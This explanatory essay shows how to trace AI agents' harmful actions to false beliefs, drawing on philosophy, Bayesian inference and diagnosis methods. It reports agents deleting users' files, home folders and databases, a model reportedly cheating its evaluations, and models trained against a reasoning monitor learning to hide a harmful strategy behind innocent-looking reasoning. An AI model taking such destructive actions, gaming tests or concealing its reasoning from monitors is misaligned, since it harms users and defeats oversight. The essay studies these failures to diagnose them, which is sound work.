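# Using stated reasons to find the false belief behind a bad action

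## What it means to trace a bad action to one false belief

To trace a bad action to a false belief, an investigator looks for a false statement among the reasons a person or machine gives for a harmful or mistaken action, then corrects that statement in the hope of preventing the action and others like it. Teachers use this method to diagnose wrong sums, and chess players use it on lost games. Researchers now also apply it to language models (programs that produce text) and software agents (language models that can run commands on a computer).

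Suppose a user asks a software agent to free some space on a laptop. The agent deletes a folder of photographs and writes that this was safe because the folder was backed up, but there was no backup. The user could tell the agent the truth about the backup, but whether that would make it behave better next time depends on what caused the deletion.

### Four causes of one deletion

The agent may simply have believed, falsely, that the backup was real. In that case, it would have kept the folder if it had known otherwise. Real agents seem to fail this way too. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI ran a command to create a folder, and the command failed. The assistant reportedly went on as if the folder existed, and its next file moves overwrote all but one of the user's files.

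A misread instruction could have the same result. Perhaps the user wanted the agent to remove only duplicates, and the agent thought the request covered the whole folder. That belief is also false, but it is about what the user wanted, so correcting the agent about the backup would not change it.

Or the agent may have been indifferent to the loss, meaning that neither the fate of the photographs nor the backup it mentioned influenced its choice. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and grades each partly by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Such cases need not involve a factual mistake.

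A bad action can also be a slip. An agent may have logged that the backup failed, and may answer correctly when someone asks about it, yet still send the deletion command, much as a tired person throws away the wrong envelope.

Published cases are hard to sort into these four. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* relayed a developer's account of an agent that deleted the user's home folder, apparently because it mistook the folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place. That looks like a false belief, but the agent's only explanation was "Sorry, typo", which describes a slip.

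The same difficulty had come up a month earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said that in a handful of cases the model tried to point the variable that holds the home folder's location to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by "an honest mistake". The Decoder reported this account alongside the model's system card, OpenAI's technical report on it, which documents that the model can take destructive actions instead of asking the user. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI attributes the misconduct in that report partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". A mistaken path and overeagerness can both lead a model to delete a home folder, but they need different fixes.

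Rereading the agent's message separates the causes less well than asking what the agent would have done if someone had told it, just before it acted, that no backup existed. An agent with the false belief would have stopped, while one that misread the request or gave the loss no weight would have deleted the folder anyway. A slip is harder to identify this way because the agent already had the information, so a reminder might have prevented the deletion, but running the task again might have too. Without such a test, the message is only probabilistic evidence of a false belief, and its strength depends on how often the other causes would produce the same words.

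### Beliefs and stated reasons

For this kind of diagnosis, a belief is a proposition that the agent treats as true when it answers or acts, whether or not it is true. The definition does not depend on whether the agent is conscious. Beliefs in this sense can conflict, since an agent can answer one way and act another, as in the slip.

A stated reason is whatever an agent offers as its grounds for an action, before or after acting. Usually it is a statement about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful. When Othello deliberates, he thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done, not about his own states of mind. The entry therefore separates his motivating reason, her supposed infidelity, from the reason that explains the killing, the fact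 that he believes her unfaithful.

The case of the deleted folder has the same structure. The agent's message is about a backup. If the message is honest, the agent deleted the folder because it treated the backup as real. An investigator has to infer the belief from the statement and then connect the belief to the action. How reliable those steps are depends a good deal on the form of the stated reason.

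A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts. The model produces its later words partly from its earlier ones, so this text can help cause the action, but it may not.

When an agent gives an after-the-fact explanation, it may already know how things turned out, and it may have an angry user to answer. Some of these explanations name no belief. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reported that an agent that wiped a company's database and its backups explained, "I guessed instead of verifying." In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent blamed the loss on "my own carelessness". Before an investigator can correct anything, someone has to work out what the agent had taken to be true. Explanations also serve several purposes.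 *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the uses of human explanation, along with correcting the explainer's internal model and blaming one component of it.

A program that reasons from stored facts and rules can print a formal proof, or rule trace, showing which facts it used and the order in which it applied the rules. If the folder agent worked this way, its trace would contain an entry for the backup and a rule that permits deleting anything with a backup. The trace records the steps that led to the answer, as long as the program works the way its designers describe.

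Along with its chosen move, a chess engine prints the line of play it predicts for both sides. This line implies claims that others can check, such as that the opponent has no better reply than the one shown, even though it doesn't state them as beliefs.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, meaning that it reports what produced the action, and its plausibility, meaning that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Research on language models relies on this distinction because the models can write a convincing reason for almost anything. Readers can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

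Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because the odd highlights would warn them off bad answers, but the highlights contain no information about how the model reached any answer. An explanation can therefore help people avoid bad answers and still be useless for finding a belief to correct.

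They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. To help trace a bad action to a false belief, the agent's message about the backup can omit nearly everything that went on inside the model, provided it gets one decisive cause right.

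In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a more detailed standard for chains of thought. The written steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them and not on some undisclosed factor, and the text must disclose every causally important factor. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. Requiring soundness fits badly with a search for false beliefs, because a faithful account of a bad deletion ought to contain the mistake.

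Barez and colleagues test the first requirement by replacing a statement with its negation and checking whether the conclusion changes. The same test works for the folder. If the agent still deletes the folder after its reasoning is changed to "there is no backup", its stated belief in a backup did not affect the decision. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. Edited reasoning may look unlike anything the model would write by itself, and a change in behaviour may then come from the strangeness of the text.

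They also describe a case in which a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports "no obstacles ahead". This false report seems to explain a collision, so engineers who trust it will look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the actual fault was in the classification.

Researchers disagree about how often chains of thought mislead in this way. Barez and colleagues hold that it is frequent. Some of the researchers they discuss reply that on hard tasks a model must write out the steps to reach its answer, so the text is part of the computation. Measurements alone do not settle the matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and may give conflicting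 results.

### The chain of conditions

A targeted correction is a change aimed at one identified belief, as opposed to penalising the action or reteaching the whole subject. For a stated reason to lead to a successful one, all of the following must hold:

1. The stated belief is false. No backup of the photographs exists.
2. The agent holds it. It treats the photographs as safe elsewhere too, for example when the user asks about them.
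3. It caused the action. With everything else the same, an agent that treated the backup as missing would have kept the folder.
4. An investigator can pick it out from the other stated beliefs, such as that the disk was nearly full or that the user no longer wanted the photographs.
5. Correcting it changes this action and similar ones without damage elsewhere. The agent now spares other folders that have no backup, and it still deletes files that do have one.

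An agent can hold a belief without acting on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, a point that was central to Donald Davidson's argument that reasons are causes. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, make the same point about methods for reading a model's internal states. Such a method may show that the model represents a concept without showing that the concept played any part in the decision. The folder agent may well have believed there was a backup and deleted the photographs for another reason. It may also have had two sufficient reasons, in which case correcting only one would not have prevented the deletion.

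An example from the same paper helps to separate the false belief from the circumstances around it. Debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the car read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car speeds up, hits a bump that it could not have observed, and crashes into a wall. The misreading is the false belief. The debris caused it, while the bump contributed to the crash without affecting anything the car represented. Levelling the road would have prevented this crash but left the misreading in place. Similarly, Sottiaux found that most of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened when users gave the model full access and no sandbox, meaning no barrier between the model's commands and the rest of the machine. A barrier could have saved the files without correcting anything the model treated as true. The debris matters for the fifth condition. If the folder agent believed that a backup existed because of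 an out-of-date log, correcting the agent once will not help for long, because it will get the same false belief from the log again tomorrow.

Each kind of evidence tests only some of these links, and the rest have to be assumed. Tutoring studies provide evidence on whether a student holds a belief, because a misconception (a stable false belief or faulty rule, also called a bug in research on arithmetic) produces a recognisable pattern of errors. They also test whether a correction carries over to new problems. In programs that answer only from their stated beliefs, those beliefs cause the answers by design, so the remaining questions are which belief led to a bad answer and what happens after it is corrected. With a game engine, a deeper search can show that the expected line of play was wrong, and at which move.

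For language models, the causal link needs experiments. In some, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model's stated reason mentions it. In others, they use resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point in its reasoning and counting how often it ends in the same action. Benchmarks of failed runs test whether anyone can find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Belief editing changes what a trained model treats as true by altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it tests the last link, including side effects. Investigators of real incidents have to examine all five links at once, often with little evidence. METR notes that the public material on an incident is in many cases very limited.

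### Why the agent cannot point to the error

A sincere agent cannot say, at the time of acting, which of its reasons is false. Wittgenstein remarked that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no significant use in the first person present tense, because calling one's own belief false means giving it up. McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox* describes a closely related puzzle from G. E. Moore. It may be raining while a person does not believe that it is, yet it would be absurd for that person to say both things.

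The online essay *Wittgenstein was wrong* objects that people do not fully give up a belief when they first recognise that it is false. That seems right, and it describes some slips well. But the objection applies only to beliefs the agent has already recognised as false, and the dangerous beliefs are the ones it still takes to be true.

An agent can at least say which of its beliefs it has not checked, which shows an investigator where to look first. It can also say afterwards that it was wrong about the backup, but by then something else has revealed the truth, and the statement has the weaknesses of any after-the-fact explanation.

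So someone has to compare the stated beliefs with the world. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a general rule that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it and must rest on something the explanation cannot shape. Asking the agent whether it is sure fails the second requirement. Opening the backup drive meets both, but it settles only the first condition in the chain. An agent may state a dozen things during a task, and several may be false, but most of the false ones are harmless.

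### Correcting the belief or penalising the action

Penalising the deletion without correcting the belief behind it might stop the agent from deleting folders, but an agent that still treats the photographs as backed up could lose them in other ways. It may assure the user that they are safe just before a repair shop wipes the disk, or overwrite them with newer files of the same name. The penalty may not prevent these mistakes, because the agent doesn't issue a delete command in either case. The penalty may also make the agent refuse to delete anything, including files with good backups. Correcting the belief addresses both the deletion and the related mistakes, provided that the belief caused them.

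If the agent was indifferent to the loss, correcting its belief about the backup won't change its behaviour, and penalising or blocking the command works better. Penalising the stated reason is riskier. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the harmful strategy. With similar training, the folder agent could learn never to mention backups while still holding the false belief, and the investigator would lose the clue to it.

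## Theory: what an action and a stated reason reveal about belief

An action alone rarely shows what an agent believed, because agents with different beliefs and goals can do the same thing. Suppose the folder agent values the freed disk space at 1 unit and puts the loss at L units if the photographs disappear for good. If it assigns probability q to a backup existing, its expected gain from deleting is 1 − (1 − q)L, and it deletes if this is above zero. An agent with L = 10 deletes only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that there is a backup, while one with L = 0.5 deletes even if it is certain that there is none. Someone who sees only the deletion can infer that (1 − q)L is below 1, but can't determine q or L.

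Human behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and falsely believed the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the return box.

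### Inverse planning

Inverse planning starts from a model of how beliefs and goals produce actions, then runs it backwards to infer beliefs and goals from what an agent did. For a belief b, a goal g and an action a, the formula is:

P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(b, g)

The left side is the probability that the agent had this belief and this goal, given its action. To get it, an observer multiplies how likely such an agent was to act this way by how likely the combination was beforehand, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *AutoToM* (2025) notes that the method assumes the agent acts rationally. In practice researchers usually assume something weaker, that better actions are more likely:

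P(a | b, g) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

Here Q(a) is the value that an agent with belief b and goal g expects from action a, and the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent. β sets how reliably the agent picks the action with the highest Q(a), and when β is zero the agent chooses at random.

An agent that is 95 per cent sure of the backup and puts the loss at 10 expects to gain 0.5 from deleting the folder and nothing from keeping it. So does an agent that is certain there is no backup and puts the loss at 0.5. The formula therefore gives both the same chance of deleting the folder at every value of β, so the deletion is not evidence for one over the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that when two theories make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability.

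A sequence of actions can reveal more about an agent's beliefs than a single action can. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the calculation for a sequence, with terms for each action, how it changes the world, and how the agent updates its belief afterwards. The same inversion, from actions back to beliefs, can be applied to a student's wrong answers.

Baker and colleagues tested such a model on short animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one, the student walks past a Korean truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. The model infers that the student most wanted a Mexican truck, which never appears, and had thought it might be behind the building. Across the trials they analysed, the model's estimates of what the student wanted correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings of 16 people, and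 its estimates of what the student believed correlated at 0.76. For a simpler version, in which the student always knows where every truck is, the correlation for beliefs was only 0.11.

These figures measure agreement with human observers. The animated students had no beliefs, so the experiment could not test whether the observers were right. The gap between 0.90 and 0.76 fits an explanation that Baker and colleagues offer: a hand moving towards a glass shows that a person wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks the glass contains.

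### Why more behaviour may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing an agent's behaviour, however extensively, need not reveal what it wants or what mistakes it makes. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all its biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's complete behaviour in every situation.

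For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. This holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour would add no information.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair, its goals and its way of choosing actions, and measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the agent's behavior. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, it values exactly the actions it happens to take. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair also fits the behavior with about the same complexity,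 and describes an agent that has the opposite goals and always does badly at achieving them.

They count false beliefs among the limits on human planning, so in their scheme a false belief about the backup is part of the planner. An observer who cannot separate the planner from the reward therefore cannot tell whether the agent wanted to keep the photographs and was mistaken about the backup, or wanted them gone and was not mistaken.

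Program length depends on the programming language, and the proofs of this result cover only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they consider an observer who must learn both the goals and the way of acting on them from a single stream of data. Most other work assumes the way of acting in advance.

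### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that working out what someone thinks is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. An example would be that most users' assistants are not trying to destroy photographs.

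Even an observer who assumes that the agent plans perfectly needs further assumptions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) count 211 unknown quantities in a problem with ten situations and two possible actions, while complete knowledge of the behaviour provides only ten known quantities. Knowing the goal helps a great deal. They cite a study of professional tennis servers, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game. By assuming this and restricting the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer from the serves how the players thought each serve direction affected their chances of winning. Similarly, if the folder agent is known to put the loss of the photographs at 10, its decision to delete them shows that it was at least 90 per cent sure of the backup.

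Several common assumptions are unsuitable here because they rule out the false belief an investigator is looking for. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simplifies its version of the inverse-planning formula by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Under either assumption, an investigator could never conclude that the agent was wrong about the backup.

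Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, similarly assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. Even then, observing it there may not be enough to predict what it will do elsewhere. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and two different models of the disease fit all the data equally well. Suppose the patients now also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model gives the two treatments success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI's choice depends on which model it has learned. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities. So an agent that behaves well after a correction in one setting may still have a model that predicts wrongly in another.

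Evidence from inside the agent can also help identify which goal and belief led to an action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. Both explanations predict the call. If Alice were a program, someone could tell the explanations apart by checking whether her code estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variables mean what their names suggest.

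When nobody can read the code, the investigator has to fall back on the stated reason.

### The deleted folder in numbers

To illustrate how much the investigator learns from the message about the backup, suppose that before reading it, they give probability 0.4 to a false belief in the backup, 0.3 to a misread instruction and 0.3 to indifference. All three predict the deletion equally well, so the deletion doesn't change these probabilities.

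The agent then says, "It was backed up." An agent with the false belief would say this with probability 0.9. An agent that misread the request would usually talk about the request instead, so it would say this with probability 0.2. An indifferent agent needs some excuse and would pick this one with probability 0.5. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching probability of the statement gives 0.36, 0.06 and 0.15, which add up to 0.57. The false belief now has probability 0.36 / 0.57, or about 0.63.

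Next, the investigator reruns the task from just before the deletion and tells the agent that there is no backup. If the agent had falsely believed there was one, this would stop it with probability 0.95. If it had misread the request, the probability would be 0.3, since the news might make it check what the user wanted. If it was indifferent, the probability would be 0.1.

| Cause | At the start | After the message | If the agent then stops | If it deletes anyway |
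|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief in the backup | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Misread instruction | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Indifference | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

An agent with the false belief is 4.5 times as likely to mention the backup in its message as one that misread the request, but only 1.8 times as likely as an indifferent one. The message is therefore better evidence against a misreading than against indifference. Most of the evidence against indifference comes from the rerun, where an agent with the false belief is 9.5 times as likely to stop as an indifferent one.

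The message is weaker evidence when agents without the false belief are also likely to send it. If an indifferent agent would mention a backup 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because such excuses have satisfied users before, the message raises the probability of the false belief only to 0.52. If the agent that misread the request would also mention a backup just as often, the probability stays at 0.4. The rerun would still help in that case, raising the probability to 0.76 if the agent stopped.

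The calculation also depends on listing the right causes. It leaves out slips, for example, which a reminder might also have prevented, so 0.91 is somewhat too high if slips are common. Language models can act against what they report. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes three examples in which a model correctly said that a move was blocked and then made it.

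### A failed prediction refutes only a set of beliefs

So far the false belief has been a single statement, "the photographs are backed up", but that statement depends on several others. The agent may have believed that last night's backup finished, that it included the photo folder and that the backup drive still works. If all three are true, the user can restore the photographs, so a failed restore shows only that at least one of them is false.

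The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experimenter in physics never tests one hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction also takes assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. W. V. Quine extended the idea to knowledge in general in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. In Quine's stronger version, a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs.

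An investigator who accepts the weaker point can still look for the false belief. The backup log is more direct evidence of whether the backup finished than a failed restore is. Checking the log also relies on assumptions, such as that it belongs to the right computer, but these are usually easier to verify. The investigator should find out which beliefs an action relied on before blaming one of them.

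### Minimal diagnoses

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave a general method for narrowing down the possible causes of a failure. He wrote it for systems such as electronic circuits, where an engineer knows how the parts should behave but sees the whole behave differently. The method begins with conflicts, which *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines as sets of components that cannot all be working, given what is known about the system. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict, and it is minimal if no component can be dropped from it.

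Beliefs can take the place of components. Suppose the agent deletes a photo folder because it believes that the backup includes photographs (p) and that last night's backup finished (q). It also deletes a documents folder because it believes q and that the backup includes documents (r). Neither folder can be restored, so there are two conflicts, {p, q} and {q, r}. A false q would explain both failures, but if q is true, p and r must both be false. The minimal diagnoses are q alone, or p with r. Blaming p and q together would also cover both conflicts, but it isn't minimal because q alone is enough.

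The method identifies candidate diagnoses but does not assign them probabilities. If each belief has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that only q is false is 0.081 and the chance that only p and r are false is 0.009, so the first diagnosis is nine times as likely. But if the investigator has already checked the log and puts the chance that q is false at 1 per cent, the figures become 0.0081 and 0.0099, and the second diagnosis is slightly more likely. Trying to restore a third folder that the backup definitely included would help to decide between them.

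Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's published algorithm can miss some diagnoses under certain conditions, and they published a corrected version. A bigger difficulty in applying the method to agents is getting the conflicts it needs as input. An engineer can take them from a circuit's design, but an investigator often has only the agent's own account of which beliefs it relied on. If the agent leaves q out of that account, the method will attribute the error to p and r.

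### Having a reason and acting for it

Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that reasons are causes. For Davidson, a reason for acting combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action is of that kind. The folder agent wants to free space without losing anything, and believes that deleting this folder will do that.

Many philosophers at the time held that giving a reason makes an action intelligible without saying what caused it. Davidson replied that this leaves out the difference between having a reason and acting for it. Suppose a woman takes the stairs, believing that the exercise is good for her and also, wrongly, that the lift is broken. Both beliefs make her action intelligible, but she may have acted only on the second. Davidson argued that the best account of the difference is that the reason she acted on caused the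 action. On this account, if she acted only on her belief about the lift, telling her that the lift works would change what she does, but persuading her that stairs are bad exercise would not.

A belief and a desire can cause what someone does without being their reason for doing it, as Davidson himself pointed out in 1973. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold, but they are not his reason for loosening it. Similarly, the folder agent's belief that a backup exists might lead it to open the backup settings, where it copies the wrong path and deletes the photographs by accident. Correcting the belief would have prevented that deletion, but it would do little to stop the agent from copying a wrong path again.

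### When two beliefs are each enough

Suppose the agent believes that the photographs are backed up and that the user no longer wants them. Correcting one of these beliefs will stop the agent from deleting the folder only if it needs both beliefs to do so.

| Belief corrected | Agent for which either belief is enough | Agent that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Deletes | Deletes |
| The backup only | Deletes | Keeps |
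| The user's wishes only | Deletes | Keeps |
| Both | Keeps | Keeps |

An investigator who corrects one belief at a time would wrongly conclude that neither belief mattered to the agent in the middle column. A second sufficient reason also affects the earlier calculation. Suppose many agents with the false belief had such a reason, so that news of the missing backup stopped them with probability 0.6 instead of 0.95. An agent that carried on would then have a 0.45 chance of holding the false belief, instead of 0.09.

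Reiter's calculation can find the corrections that would work. The investigator lists each set of beliefs that is enough to produce the action, and a successful correction must remove at least one belief from every set. If the sets are {backup} and {user's wishes}, it must remove both beliefs. If each of these beliefs leads to deletion only when combined with a third, such as that the disk is nearly full, removing the third is enough. But this is a correction only if the third belief is false. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) builds this requirement into a formal logic that separates what is true from what the agent believes, so that a user can correct the agent's beliefs about the world.

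Without a record of which beliefs the agent combined to reach its decision, the investigator has to search by correcting different sets of stated beliefs and rerunning the agent. A dozen beliefs allow 12 single corrections, 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations in all. Such a record would make most of those reruns unnecessary.

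## Programs that answer only from their stated beliefs

Some programs keep such a record automatically, because they can reach a conclusion only by combining stored or stated beliefs. An investigator still has to find which belief is faulty, and researchers have worked on methods for this since the 1970s.

### Tracing a wrong diagnosis through MYCIN's rules

MYCIN was a program that recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. To identify a bacterium, MYCIN looked for rules that could conclude what it was, then used patient data or other rules to establish whether their conditions held. Randall Davis wrote a second program, TEIRESIAS, which recorded each consultation and helped a medical expert trace a mistake back through MYCIN's reasoning.

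Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, goes through one session in full. MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely causes of a patient's bloodstream infection. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria were missing from the list. The search then went as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong name. This rule gives weak support (0.3) to *Pseudomonas* if the bacterium has certain laboratory features and its category is unknown.
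2. The expert accepted the rule but said that the condition about the category should have failed. MYCIN should have worked out that the bacterium belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established this category, and marked the conditions on which they had failed. One of them applied only to infections caught in hospital. The expert said that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.
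4. The remaining possibility was a missing rule, so the expert typed one in. TEIRESIAS compared it with MYCIN's other rules about categories and suggested an extra condition, that the bacterium had entered through the gut. The expert agreed.

When TEIRESIAS reran the consultation, the one new rule fixed all three errors. *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list, and the two missing bacteria appeared because another rule could now use the category.

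The session was a demonstration rather than a test, since Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a single rule. "Dr. Davis" also appears in the log as the author of the replacement rule, so he apparently played the expert too. He says that adding one rule at a time suits programs that are nearly complete, where a mistake may well come from one or a few missing rules. The rerun covered only one patient, so the session provides little evidence on whether a correction causes errors for other patients. Davis describes the effect of a new rule on all the others as a difficult problem that he had considered only briefly.

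### Finding the one wrong step

In 1982 Ehud Shapiro proposed a more general procedure called algorithmic debugging. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how the debugger arranges a computation as a tree, with the final result at the top and, below each result, the intermediate results used to produce it. The debugger then prompts an expert, usually the programmer, to judge whether particular results are right. The search ends at a wrong result when all the results directly below it are right. The piece of code that produced this wrong result must be at fault, because it turned correct inputs into an incorrect output.

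If the final result is wrong, there must be at least one such step. If everything directly below the final result is right, the last step is at fault. Otherwise, something directly below it is wrong, and the same reasoning applies to that result. Since the tree is finite, the search must eventually reach a faulty step.

Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, give the example of a program that should sort numbers into ascending order but turns [1, 3] into [3, 1]. It sorts a list by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest, and inserting the first number where it belongs. The programmer answers four questions:

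| Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|
| Sorting [1, 3] gives [3, 1] | No |
| Sorting [3] gives [3] | Yes |
| Inserting 1 into [3] gives [3, 1] | No |
| Inserting 1 into an empty list gives [1] | Yes |

The third result is wrong, but the fourth, which was used to compute it, is right. So the fault is in the rule for inserting a number into a non-empty list. That rule has "greater than or equal to" where it should have "less than or equal to". The programmer can find the faulty rule without looking at the code.

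The order of the questions matters more in longer computations. Suppose a computation is a chain of 16 steps, each using the result of the one before, and the final result is wrong. An expert who checks the results from the beginning may have to answer as many as 15 questions, or about 8.4 on average if every step is equally likely to be at fault. Starting with step 8 is quicker. If its result is right, the fault lies in steps 9 to 16, and if it is wrong, the fault lies in steps 1 to 8. Each further question halves the remaining steps, so four questions are always enough for 16 steps, and ten are enough for 1,024.

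In a branching tree, the debugger asks about a result that has about half of the remaining computation below it. A "yes" rules out that branch, and a "no" limits the search to it. Some trees do not divide well. If the final result depends directly on 15 separate results with nothing below them, each "yes" rules out only one.

Insa and Silva tested Shapiro's halving method on 28 programs, treating each step in turn as the faulty one. It required questions about roughly 14.6 per cent of the results on average, compared with 51.2 per cent for checking them one at a time from the bottom. For the largest tree, which had 4,619 results, the averages were about 13 questions with halving and 2,310 with checking from the bottom. They also let the debugger give more weight to steps that are more likely to contain the fault, so an investigator who already suspects the backup log could start near it.

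Despite these savings, algorithmic debugging has not caught on in industry. Caballero and colleagues mainly blame the time and memory needed to build very large trees. The questions can also be hard to answer, which limits the benefit of asking fewer of them. One debugger, used on a compiler, generated a question more than 1,400 lines long.

### Storing a language model's beliefs

A language model has no list of rules that an expert can read. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their collaborators therefore built systems that draw statements out of a model and make its answers depend on them. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) began by storing a model's yes-or-no answers, with its confidence in each, and checking the answers for conflicts.

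The checks used 2,612 constraints, such as that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Most were adapted from an existing database of general knowledge. A program called a constraint solver then tried to resolve the conflicts with the lowest total penalty. It added a penalty for each constraint it left broken and for each of the model's answers it reversed.

In one case, the model had answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model's confidence in these answers is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Keeping all three breaks the constraint that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, which carries a penalty of 1. Reversing "plant" carries a penalty of 0.9, plus 0.8 for breaking the constraint that trees are plants. Reversing "vertebrate" carries a penalty of only 0.7, so the solver reverses that answer.

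BeliefBank also added the model's earlier answers to new questions. The model answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the question included its earlier statement that a swallow is not a fish. On about 12,500 statements about animals and plants, using earlier answers and constraints together raised the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, from 69.3 to 86.6.

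Resolving a conflict between beliefs can change a true belief instead of the false one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice. An early mistake could also spread through the reminders. After the model wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of that answer led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

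In a brief trial, a person who knew the facts corrected all the false beliefs in the store, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. This raised the final score by 2 points, not counting the corrected beliefs, which is a small piece of evidence that correcting a few beliefs can improve others.

The experiment also shows that a model's "yes" may mean little. The unaided model accepted about 98 per cent of the true statements, but only about 54 per cent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Such a model may accept a statement when asked and still not rely on it for anything else.

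### Building a proof from accepted statements

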